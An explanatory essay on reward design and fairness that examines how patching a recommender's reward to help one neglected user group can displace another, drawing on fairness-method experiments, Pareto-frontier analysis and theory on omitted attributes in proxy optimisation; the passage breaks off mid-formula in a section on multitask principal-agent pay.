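# Neglect that moves from group to group as a reward function is patched

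## Group returns, reward patches and the Pareto frontier

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A recommender system, which picks the next video, product or live stream for each user, can learn this way, with clicks, watch time or purchases as the reward. Whoever writes the reward decides whose satisfaction counts and how much. When designers find that the system serves one group of users badly, an obvious remedy is to change the reward in that group's favour and train again. Sometimes another group's results then get worse, and after the designers change the reward for that group too, a third group's results decline.

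The live-streaming service Twitch provides a small, measured example of this mechanism. Its recommender used to rank channels only by the predicted chance that a viewer would play them for a short while. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (Gu, Mendoza-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced this with a weighted sum of predictions for short plays, long plays, chatting, following and spending. On past data, the new ranking was better at placing channels on which established viewers went on to spend money (a score of 0.0797 against 0.0780, where 1 is a perfect ranking). It was slightly worse at placing channels that people went on to watch for long. On this measure, the score for new and occasional viewers fell from 0.2090 to 0.2071, about twice the drop for established viewers. The team then gave these newer viewers their own weights, and their score returned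 to 0.2090. In a two-week live test of the separate weights, the newer viewers watched more, while long plays among established viewers fell by 0.09%, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

This is weak evidence that helping one group hurts another. The dip for newer viewers on past data did not reappear when Twitch tried the first change live, and the model learns from labelled records of behaviour, not by reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) studies a reinforcement learner used for advertising at Pinterest. In live tests, one of its reward functions raised click rates and lowered revenue, but this is a trade-off between two objectives, not between two groups of people.

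### Returns, floors and patches

A policy is a rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. In a recommender, the situation is a user's request and the action is the item displayed. The group return is the average long-run reward that members of one group receive under a policy. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a separate return for each social group. In its setup, all groups share one reward function, but each has its own mix of starting situations and its own way of responding to the system's actions. Two groups can therefore have different returns even though the reward function does not refer to either group.

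*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) calculates group returns a little differently. Groups can overlap, and the reward at each step counts towards every group that the current state belongs to. A group's return is the sum of these rewards, so it grows with how often the group appears, and dividing it by that frequency gives an average per member. The designers maximise total reward on condition that each group's return reaches its floor, the lowest return they accept for that group. Floors may differ between groups, and a group below its floor is neglected. Rewards in the paper's model lie between 0 and 1, so some policy always meets a floor of 0, but there may be no policy that meets a higher one.

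A reward patch is a change to the reward, such as a new term or a larger weight, that designers make to help one neglected group. The simplest patches use linear weighting, where the reward is a sum of group returns with fixed weights, and a patch for group D raises D's weight. Displacement is a fall in another group's return caused by the patch. A displaced group is not necessarily neglected, because its return can fall and still be above its floor.

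### The patching loop

The procedure that leads from one neglected group to the next is ordinary engineering practice, and each step looks sensible on its own.

1. Measure the return of each group under the current policy.
2. Compare the returns with the floors and find a group that falls short.
3. Patch the reward by raising the weight on that group's results or adding a term for them.
4. Retrain the policy on the new reward.
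5. Measure every group's return again, and go back to step 2 if any group is below its floor.

Displacement goes unnoticed if the last step covers only the group that the patch was meant to help.

The same cycle appears wherever people design rewards, even when no groups are involved. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes the reward as computer code. All of them propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate its behaviour and revise. Later rounds improved results less and less, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and these rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients. Human designers work similarly. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), eight teams that had published on self-driving described how they arrived at their rewards. All eight had written a linear reward, then tuned the weights or revised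 the terms by trial and error. In *Pantheon* (2025), Cao, Xu and colleagues report that engineers at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou spent several years refining a scoring formula through expert judgement and A/B tests (live comparisons of two versions). The engineers have since replaced the formula with a neural network, but it still trains on a weighted sum, with weights chosen by an automated search.

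For *Orbit*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) spent five months with a team of 50 people who maintain product rankings for a commercial service and update the models monthly. Product managers and other colleagues complained about particular results, and turning a complaint into a change the engineers could make typically took weeks of discussion. The paper illustrates such a change with a fictional engineer who learns that a search for "30 quart coolers" returns coolers of other sizes. Her model combines four objectives: clicks with weight 3, purchases with weight 2, purchases of exact matches with weight 0.2 and purchases of popular items with weight 0.3. She raises the weight on exact matches to 1.5. Two coolers of the wrong size move down the list, and exact matches become more common near the top. But across the whole dataset, the model gets worse at ranking the items people are likely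 to buy, and fewer highly rated products appear near the top. Purchase ranking worsens most for broad, exploratory searches, where shoppers often buy things that do not match their search terms. She ends up adding an objective that applies only to searches that include a quantity.

Neglect can move between groups of people in the same way that it moves between kinds of search. The engineer finds the displacement only because she breaks the results down, which practitioners often don't do. Twelve practitioners worked on two such tasks, one in their usual notebooks and one with Yang and colleagues' interactive tool. Beyond the overall metrics and the example in the complaint, they looked at an average of 0.6 results in the notebooks and 12.4 with the tool. They also tried 3.8 distinct trade-offs in the notebooks and 10.8 with the tool. Yang and colleagues had no measure of which rankings were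 better, so these figures describe how widely people searched. They are still discouraging for the patching loop, because with ordinary tools a patch may well harm a group that nobody looks at.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to the workflow as a whole. Each new reward is one guess at how to combine several aims, so the designers see only the few policies they train, and the one they choose may be arbitrarily far from the best available. Behaviour is also hard to control by adjusting weights, because doubling the weight on power output in a power-production system need not double the output. The engineers also end up deciding trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. Using a single overall value makes decisions hard to explain afterwards. If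 a household robot breaks a vase, its owner could learn only that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. With a separate value for each aim, the owner could learn that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but made a collision with the dog 0.5% more likely. Some preferences, including a wish for fair outcomes among several people, may not fit into an additive reward, and the system has to be retrained when preferences change.

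Hayes and colleagues' evidence that hand-tuning can miss better policies comes from two studies of a wet clutch, where the aim is to engage fast and smoothly. A single hand-made reward gave acceptable results, and a later study found better policies by trying several ways of combining the two aims. One clutch is a weak basis for generalising. An alternative is to compute every policy that could be optimal for someone, but Hayes and colleagues warn that much of this effort can go into policies of very little use to anyone. They advise designers to narrow the search using what is already known about the users' preferences. A list of floors is knowledge of this kind, and a designer can write it down before training starts.

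### Four groups and one slot

Suppose a recommender has one slot to fill, four items, and four groups of users, A, B, C and D. Each group values its own item at 1 and the other three at 0. The recommender's policy is group-blind. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) defines this to mean that the choice of item may depend on past recommendations and scores, but not on any information about the current user. Such a policy shows item i on the same share of requests, p_i, for every group. Group i's return is therefore p_i, and the four returns sum to 1 because the shares do.

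Suppose every group has a floor of 0.2. The patching loop might then run like this, with invented numbers:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Neglected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | D |
| After a patch for D | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 | C |
| After a patch for C | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.23 | B |

Each patch raises the return of the group it targets. The first raises D's return by 0.14 and lowers the other groups' returns by a total of 0.14. Most of that loss is C's, whose return was already low. A loses a little with each patch but is never close to being neglected.

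The achievable set contains every combination of group returns that some policy can produce. Here it is every way of dividing 1 among four groups, which forms a tetrahedron with one corner for each of the four policies that always show the same item. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) finds the same kind of shape, a solid with flat faces, for the long-run returns in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning.

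One policy dominates another if it gives every group at least as high a return and some group a higher one. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so no group can gain from a change to one of them unless another group loses. In the four-group example, every policy is on the frontier because the returns always sum to 1. If there were a fifth item that nobody valued, a policy that showed it on a tenth of requests would produce returns summing to 0.9. That policy would not be on the frontier, because the designers could use those requests to raise any group's return without lowering the others'.

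The achievable set depends on the policy class, which is the set of policies the system can represent given its inputs and model. If the slot had to show the same item on every request, only the four corners of the tetrahedron would remain, and three groups would always get nothing. Hayes and colleagues note that policies that choose partly at random can be strictly better when there are several objectives, but that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. A policy with access to each user's group could give all four groups a return of 1.

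### Reward faults and binding frontiers

With floors of 0.2, equal shares would have given each group 0.25 and met every floor from the first round, so the sequence of neglected groups in the table was avoidable. When some policy in the policy class meets every floor, the fault lies in the reward or the training. If the floors were 0.3 instead, they would sum to 1.2 while the returns still summed to 1, and no group-blind policy could meet them all. The Pareto frontier would then be the constraint, and a further patch could only change which group falls short. The table looks the same in both cases, so a designer cannot tell them apart by watching neglect move between groups and needs a separate test of whether any policy meets all the floors at once.

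A success elsewhere can show that a poor result was avoidable. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run in which a language model wrote eight rewards for teaching a simulated robot to press a button, and each reward got the same amount of training. The best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The robot's limits can't explain the worst result, because another policy for the same robot had done the task.

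A policy can be on the Pareto frontier and still be a poor choice. Always showing item A is on the frontier, but it leaves three groups with nothing. The frontier is also not hard to reach. Cao and colleagues explain that a policy is on it if it maximises a sum in which every objective has a positive weight, because any policy that improved one objective without worsening another would have a higher sum. They discuss clicks and viewing time, but the argument applies equally to groups and holds for any positive weights, however lopsided.

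A reward can be defective even when the trade-off between groups is real. A missing term is a group or quantity that people care about but the reward does not count. Suppose the reward counts groups A, B and C but omits D, and the trained policy shows items from each of the first three on a third of requests and never shows D's. D cannot gain unless another group loses, but with floors of 0.2 this does not justify leaving D with nothing, because the other three can give up 0.2 between them and all stay above their floors. With floors of 0.3, the reward is still wrong to omit D, but at least one group will be below its floor even after D is put back.

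## Experiments on whether a fix for one group harms another

Much of the measured evidence on displacement comes from classifiers, programs that sort people into two categories, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the classifier puts in the favourable category. This rate roughly corresponds to a group return, and a fairness method, which changes the training or the predictions to help one group, roughly corresponds to a reward patch. The parallel is limited because a classifier decides each case once, while a reinforcement learner's actions change the situations it meets later.

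A fix can widen a gap somewhere else, lower another group's own results or make the whole system worse, and these are easy to confuse. Suppose a lender approves 45% of white applicants and 35% of other applicants, then adjusts its model to approve more women. If the two rates move to 50% and 35%, the racial gap widens, but neither group's approval rate falls. If they move to 43% and 33%, the gap stays the same, but both rates fall. The model may also get worse at predicting who will repay, whatever happens to the approval rates. Only a fall in a group's own results is displacement, so a wider gap is a reason to look for displacement but doesn't establish it.

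### Gaps on attributes that a fix ignores

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 fairness methods on five public datasets. One dataset covers income, one reoffending, one missed credit-card payments and two the use of healthcare. Each records two protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, race or age that can be grounds for discrimination. The researchers used each method to narrow the gap between groups on one attribute, then measured the change in the gap on the other. They did this for four kinds of model (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks) and three measures of the gap. The first measure compares selection rates, the second compares true positive rates (the share of people meriting a favourable prediction who receive one), and the third also accounts for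 how often people receive one by mistake. This gave 120 scenarios for each method, and the researchers averaged each result over 20 random splits of the data.

The gap on the ignored attribute widened in 57.5% of scenarios on average, ranging from 22.5% for the best method to 88.3% for the worst. A fix with no systematic effect on the other attribute would still widen its gap a little in about half of all scenarios, so it is more informative to count only the scenarios in which the widening was both large and statistically significant (on a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two sets of runs without assuming that they follow a bell curve). That share averaged 29.1% and ranged from 1.7% to 69.2%, so the side effects depend heavily on the method.

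One of the three worst methods, reject option classification, changes the predictions that the model is least sure about, giving favourable ones to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group. Chen and colleagues explain that when the method targets sex, many of the uncertain cases are non-white men and white women, who each have one advantaged attribute and one disadvantaged one. The method moves white women into the favourable category and non-white men out of it, which narrows the gap between the sexes but widens the gap between races. Non-white men also lose in absolute terms, so the wider gap would involve displacement in this case.

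Side effects were less common where the two attributes were positively correlated, so that people with an advantage on one tended to have an advantage on the other. This makes sense, because a single fix would help on both attributes if the same people were disadvantaged on both. The rank correlation between the strength of this overlap and harm was −0.64, but the evidence is weak. The ten pairs of dataset and target attribute come from only five datasets, and the correlations between attributes ranged only from −0.069 to 0.101. The two healthcare datasets had almost identical correlations, yet the ignored gap widened in about 69% of scenarios in one and 50% in the other.

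### Treating both attributes at once

The damage from treating one attribute alone may be avoidable if a method can treat both together with little added downside. Chen and colleagues tested methods on both attributes at once and measured the largest gap between any two of the four subgroups the attributes define, such as white men and non-white women. Three methods narrowed that gap in at least 90% of scenarios, while reject option classification did so in 6.7%.

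The extra loss in performance from treating a second attribute depends on the measure used. Accuracy fell by 2.1% on average when the methods treated one attribute and by 2.4% when they treated two. The F1 score, which is lowered by both false alarms and missed cases, fell by 0.8% and 1.7%. Much of that increase comes from Prejudice Remover, whose F1 loss grew from 3.4% to 10.4%. Without it, the average F1 losses would be about 0.6% and 0.9%. Reweighting, which changes how much each training record counts, raised the F1 score by 0.2% when it treated both attributes.

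These results suggest that much of the harm to ignored attributes came from correcting for one attribute at a time, and that the data did not make it unavoidable. They don't prove this, partly because the largest gap between subgroups can shrink even as the gap between races grows. A gap can also shrink because the better-off subgroup does worse. The experiment set no minimum acceptable result for each group, so it can't show whether any model treated every group acceptably. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the conflict between attributes is inherent in the problem or created by skewed data, in which case engineers can correct it.

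Leaving the model alone would certainly have avoided some of the harm. In 18.4% of comparisons, treating both attributes widened the subgroup gap and made predictions worse.

### Who loses when a gap narrows

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same lead author, measured each group's own results instead of the gap between groups. It tested eight methods on 32 tasks, each a combination of dataset, protected attribute and model type, again with 20 runs and the Mann-Whitney test. Across the 256 pairings of method and task, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 164 and fell in 8. The advantaged group's rate fell in 133 and rose in 19. True positive rates moved in the same directions, so the advantaged group's losses included favourable predictions that had been correct.

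This is direct evidence that helping one group often lowers another's results. The average changes were moderate. Reweighting, for example, raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the advantaged group's from 48.9% to 44.6%. The advantaged group was still selected more often, so its lower rate does not necessarily mean it was neglected.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* describes the pattern as zero-sum, which overstates it, because nothing in these tasks fixes the number of favourable predictions. MirrorFair, one of the newer methods, trains a second model on an altered copy of the data and combines the two models' predictions. It raised the overall selection rate by 2.3 percentage points on average. The researchers then applied MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. The disadvantaged group did as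 well as when the method was applied to everyone in 31 of 32 tasks, and better in the other. Accuracy did not change significantly in 28 tasks. The advantaged group had a higher selection rate in 19 tasks and a lower one in one, so much of its loss when MirrorFair was applied to everyone had not helped the disadvantaged group.

This success requires the model to use each person's group membership, which rules out a group-blind policy. The model must also be able to make more favourable predictions overall, since the selection rate rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3. A lender with a fixed budget may not be able to approve more people, and a recommender with one slot to fill can't add another. Anyone who judged the two versions by their gaps in selection rates would have preferred the more harmful one, because the gap was significantly wider in 16 tasks when only the disadvantaged group received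 the treatment.

The study also includes 12 tasks with two protected attributes and therefore four groups. Seven of the methods can handle two attributes, which gives 84 results for each group. The table ranks the groups by how often their members had the favourable outcome in the training data.

| Group | Selection rate rose | Selection rate fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 | 41 | 28 |
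| Second | 23 | 25 | 36 |
| Third | 38 | 12 | 34 |
| Least favoured | 57 | 4 | 23 |

The losses fall mainly on the groups that began with an advantage. But the third group, which ranks on the disadvantaged side, did worse in 12 of 84 results. This looks more like neglect moving from one group to another than anything in the two-group tasks does. The counts don't show whether the least favoured group gained in those same 12 results, so they can't show that one group gained because the other lost.

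A gap can also close without anyone gaining. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) gives an extreme case from the income dataset, where the favourable prediction is a high income. The original neural network made that prediction for 24.7% of people, with a gap of 26 percentage points between men and women. A method called learning fair representations cut the gap to half a point by making the favourable prediction for only 0.5% of people. Accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 76.6%, because most people in the data have lower incomes, so predicting a lower income for nearly everyone is usually right. The researchers ran the method on its default settings, and careful tuning might have prevented this. Still, someone who looked only at the gap and the accuracy would have seen a large improvement in the first and a small loss in the second.

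Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other, and many people object to it on principle. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports that earlier studies found levelling down in image and text classifiers, but the eight methods it tested mostly helped the disadvantaged group. One possible reason for the difference is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly even under a fairness constraint, then do badly on new cases. The models in the 2025 study made errors on 9% of their training data on average, and each group's results moved in the same direction on new data as in training.

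### Stereotypes in language models

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tests whether reducing one kind of stereotype in a language model strengthens another. It applies four techniques to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama, Qwen, GPT-Neo, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Prompt debiasing instructs the model to avoid a stereotype. Logit steering and activation patching both find a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the bias and subtract it from one layer or from the last five. BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights. Each of the 160 runs targeted one type of bias (gender, race, religion or profession), and the researchers then tested the model on all four, for a total of 640 evaluations.

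The test, StereoSet, presents a sentence about a person with three possible continuations: one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. The stereotype score S is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more likely than the contradicting one, so 50 indicates no preference. The coherence score C is the percentage in which it finds at least one of those two more likely than the irrelevant one. The main results use a combined score:

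C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

This score improved significantly on the targeted category in 20.6% of runs and worsened significantly on other categories in 31.5% of evaluations. But the score combines coherence and stereotyping, so it can fall when only coherence gets worse. A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 72. If its coherence drops to 80, it gets 64, even though its preference for stereotypes is the same. The 31.5% therefore includes an unknown share of cases in which the model only became worse at language. When Chand and colleagues plotted changes in the stereotype score alone, many runs did show less stereotyping on the target and more elsewhere, which is better evidence that bias moved.

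Many of the fixes also failed on their own targets. Logit steering lowered the stereotype score on its target in only 35% of runs, and BiasEdit, the most successful technique, did so in 72.5%. When the target was profession, the combined score for profession fell by an average of 3.16 points. These experiments are therefore a poor model of a reward patch that helps its intended group and hurts another.

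The statistics also warrant some caution. Chand and colleagues report t-tests for two averages: the 3.16-point fall, and a fall of 3.20 points on profession when the target was race. Both were significant at the 5% level, but there are sixteen pairings of target and tested category, and if all sixteen were tested, about one such result would be likely by chance. In the main text, they don't name the test behind the 20.6% and 31.5% figures. Religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations on untargeted categories, but it has only 78 examples, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points. More fundamentally, StereoSet measures which sentences a model assigns high probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether any group of users would receive better or worse service.

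### Changes inside a group

A group's average outcome can stay the same while the outcomes of individual members change. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary classifier with replacements from several fairness methods on each of five datasets, after tuning the replacements to similar accuracy and fairness. On every dataset, of the people whose predictions were changed by at least one method, fewer than 9% had them changed by all of the methods. This is a strict test, because a person is excluded if even one method leaves their prediction unchanged, but the result still leaves little doubt that the choice of method determines who gains and who loses.

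With some methods, even retraining changes which people get a different prediction. One of them changed the prediction for an average of 18.9% of people in the income data, but only 0.06% had a changed prediction in all ten training runs. Reject option classification, which involves no randomness, changed the prediction for the same 11.2% every time. Also on the income data, one replacement gave the favourable prediction to about 17% of people and another to about 9%, although their fairness scores were similar.

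Goethals and colleagues studied how a model ranks the members of one group, comparing rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On Dutch census data, a method designed to preserve order within groups scored 0.99 for both men and women. On the income data, a method called learning fair representations scored 0.002 for women and 0.034 for men, which means it reordered both groups almost at random. Methods that only adjust a finished model's decisions don't change its scores or its ranking, though one of them picks at random whose decision to reverse.

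If the training data is unfair to some women compared with other women, a fair model should reorder them. Goethals and colleagues prove that without such unfairness, the best fair decisions keep the original order within each group, and a different cut-off for each group is enough. Using separate cut-offs requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and may be unlawful in some settings.

A designer in the patching loop can miss all of this. One who tracks only men and women may see women's return rise and never learn that some women now do worse. If those women have something in common, such as age, they are a displaced group that nobody has defined.

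### One fix and several

Each of these five studies compares a model before and after a single intervention, which corresponds to one pass through the patching loop. None trains a recommender or a reinforcement learner on a changed reward. The studies support the claim that a patch can cause displacement, but they can't show how often a second patch harms a third group or whether the process settles down.

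Chen and colleagues treated two attributes together because, they argue, treating them one after the other would not preserve the first fix. Reweighting the data for race, for instance, can undo the weights chosen for sex. They did not test that sequence. Their argument also applies less directly to a designer who adds a term to a reward and keeps the old ones, since the earlier patch remains, though it now competes with the new term. Chand and colleagues are more hopeful about working in sequence and propose treating the categories of bias one at a time, in order of how independent each is from the others, but they have not tested this either.

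## How a group left out of the reward pays for the others

The effects of several rounds of patching can be worked out in theory, at least for rewards with a missing term. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several things but writes a reward that includes only some of them. A system then optimises that reward as far as resources allow.

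### The omitted-attribute theorem

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and the designer's utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a cost function, which also rises with every attribute, must stay at or below zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer can't write down the full utility function, so the system gets a proxy that rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and ignores the rest. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

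Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which has high diversity and well-being. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. It ends below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy counts.

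For example, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of two of the four attributes. The system ends with about 7.1 of each counted attribute and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. An even split, with 5 of each, would total 20. Even a lopsided start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 would total 16.

According to the theorem, if the optimisation settles in some state, every uncounted attribute is at its lower bound there. This requires a continuous proxy that rises with each counted attribute and a continuous cost function that rises with every attribute. To prove this, suppose the system has settled while an uncounted attribute is above its lower bound. Lowering that attribute slightly frees resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase a counted attribute raises the proxy, so the proxy was not at its maximum and the system had not settled.

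This outcome may be harmless if the uncounted attributes matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem, giving conditions under which utility ends up below any chosen level. The set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes a state either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. An uncounted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

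*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and finds that the answer depends a lot on how far the attributes can fall. In one example, utility is happiness plus beauty, neither can be negative, and 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty can be at most 20. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness gives about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't go below zero. Neth also objects that requiring compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can fail for those functions too. Neth's alternative condition is that some attribute the proxy leaves out starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start.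 When this condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

### From attributes to groups

Neth points out that an attribute can be one person's well-being, so it can also be a group's return. The first theorem then implies that a group missing from the reward ends up with the lowest return the system can give it. With a floor for each group, the argument no longer needs a utility function or a comparison with the starting point. A group left out of the reward is neglected if its floor is above its lowest possible return.

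This reading assumes the groups compete, so that taking something from an omitted group always frees something for a counted one. It also assumes one group's return can fall while the others stay the same, which isn't true of groups with similar tastes. If group D valued A's item at 0.5, D would still get 0.5 under a reward that counted only A. Omitted groups are probably at greatest risk when their tastes differ most from everyone else's.

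The system also has to keep optimising until it reaches the extreme. Neth stresses that the theorem concerns the long run and does not show how quickly the system gets there. A recommender trained on limited data may stop well short. Neither paper tests this by training a system. The nearest evidence Neth cites is an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on reinforcement learning with a simplified reward model. True performance also rose and then fell in that experiment, but it did not involve groups of users.

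### Adding the groups one at a time

The group-blind recommender has four groups and one slot, and the groups' returns sum to 1. Suppose the reward is the sum of the square roots of the returns of the groups it counts. A square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so extra return adds most to the reward when it goes to the counted group with the least. The reward is therefore highest when the counted groups have equal shares. With two counted groups, shares of 0.5 each give a reward of 1.414, while shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give 1.407.

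The designers start with A and add one group in each round.

| Groups counted | A | B | C | D | Groups below a floor of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B, C, D |
| A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | C, D |
| A, B, C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | D |
| A, B, C, D | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | None |

Only uncounted groups get nothing. Each patch also takes from groups that designers helped earlier: B gets 1/2 when it joins the list, then loses 1/6 to the patch for C and another 1/12 to the patch for D. But these losses never push a counted group below 0.2. The process ends when the fourth group is added, because no group is left out after that. The sum of the square roots of all four groups' shares rises with each patch, from 1 to 1.41, 1.73 and finally 2.

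In this example, C and D already have nothing in the first round, and the list of neglected groups only gets shorter, so the neglect doesn't move from group to group. Designers who learned of one neglected group at a time, perhaps through complaints, would think the neglect was moving.

Neglect moves from group to group if the reward can include only three groups at a time, for instance because measuring each group's satisfaction requires an expensive survey. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include this kind of limit in their model. If the reward counts A, B and C, D gets nothing. Replacing C with D gives D a third of the requests and leaves C with nothing. The designers could keep swapping groups forever, even though equal shares would meet every group's floor of 0.2.

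If every group has a floor of 0.3, no group-blind policy can meet all four floors at once. When the reward counts only A, B and C, each of them gets 1/3 and only D is below its floor. Adding D to the reward gives each group 1/4, which puts all four below their floors, so anyone who judged the patch by the number of neglected groups would call it a failure.

A complete list doesn't guarantee a good result even when the floors are compatible. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the model to proxies that count every attribute but trade them off differently from the designer. They prove that, when the attributes are bounded, some such proxy drives true utility to a given level or lower if and only if the Pareto frontier contains a point with utility that low. In the four-group recommender, giving everything to A is on the frontier,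 so some reward that counts all four groups leads there, such as a weighted sum of returns with weight 2 on A and 1 on each of the others. Cross and colleagues show only that bad proxies exist, not how likely designers are to end up with one. Weighted sums can also make neglect rotate among groups that the reward already counts, which the next section covers.

### When serving the omitted group costs nothing

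If the policy can see each user's group, it can give all four groups a return of 1. Each group's return can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of what the others get, so lowering D's return doesn't allow a higher one for A, B or C. The theorem's condition on the cost function then fails, and optimisation no longer pushes D's return to zero.

But nothing protects D either. A reward that counts only A, B and C reaches its maximum of 3 whenever those groups get their own items, whether D's return is 0 or 1. D's treatment then depends on accidents, such as the policy's initial settings, or on any small extra term in the reward. Suppose a sponsor pays to promote item A, and the designers add to the reward 0.01 times the share of requests on which the policy shows it. This bonus is too small to change what B and C see, because showing them the wrong item would lose more reward than it gained. Showing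 D the wrong item loses no reward, so the policy shows item A to D every time, and D's return is 0.

D's return is 0 because the reward leaves D out. Adding D raises its return to 1 without lowering the other three groups' returns, although the sponsor loses some exposure. Designers who mistook D's result for evidence of a conflict with the other groups might settle for an unnecessary compromise.

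The new term has to measure the right thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for reaching an intermediate step makes the best policy stay there and never reach the goal. A term that counted D's visits instead of its satisfaction might similarly teach the system to keep D's members coming back without showing them what they want. A later section covers ways of adding terms safely.

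### Missing quantities and hidden subgroups

The theorem also applies to quantities, and designers are likely to omit the ones that are hard to measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely difficult.

A reward can count every group and still miss a quantity that matters to all of them. For example, an average can hide a fall in reach, the number of people a service serves. If half of group D's members have a return of 0.4 and half have 0.1, the group's average is 0.25. If the second half leave, the average rises to 0.4, and the group meets a floor of 0.3 because the system has driven away the people it served worst. A reward can also miss cost, as when a patch pays for one group's discounts from a budget that all groups share.

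Long-term satisfaction is a slightly different case because designers often use clicks as a proxy for it. Neth shows that the theorem also covers proxies that measure something other than what the designer cares about. Clicks and satisfaction may be correlated in past data, but where the same slot can't maximise both, a system that optimises clicks will reduce satisfaction to get more clicks.

A list of groups can also look complete when it isn't. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an imagined population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A classifier gives the favourable result to all the black men and white women, and to none of the black women or white men. Half of each race and half of each gender get it, so separate checks by race and by gender find nothing wrong. The paper reports that standard machine-learning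 methods produce similar violations on real data.

A reward can miss the neglect of a subgroup in the same way. Suppose it depends only on the average returns of men, women, black people and white people, and the four subgroups are equal in size. If black men and white women get a return of 1 while black women and white men get 0, all four averages are 0.5. Giving everyone 0.5 produces the same averages, so both policies get the same reward.

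Listing every combination of protected attributes soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues count 2 to the power of d groups for d attributes, so 18 attributes would give 262,144. The amount of data required grows much more slowly, but searching for a badly treated group is still computationally hard in the worst case, even when the groups have a simple structure. In practice, ordinary learning methods can often find one. On a dataset about communities and crime, the researchers trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a large class of groups defined by 18 attributes.

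A system cannot be fair to every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of group deserve protection. Patching ended in the four-group example because there were exactly four groups, but real designers may not have a complete list of groups.

### Paying for what an employer can measure

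Economists studied a similar problem in how employers pay workers long before reinforcement learning became common. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the two as closely related. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

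In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, weighing the pay against the personal cost of the effort. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all, and it is best for the worker to do some of each. The best rate of pay for task 1 is then

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

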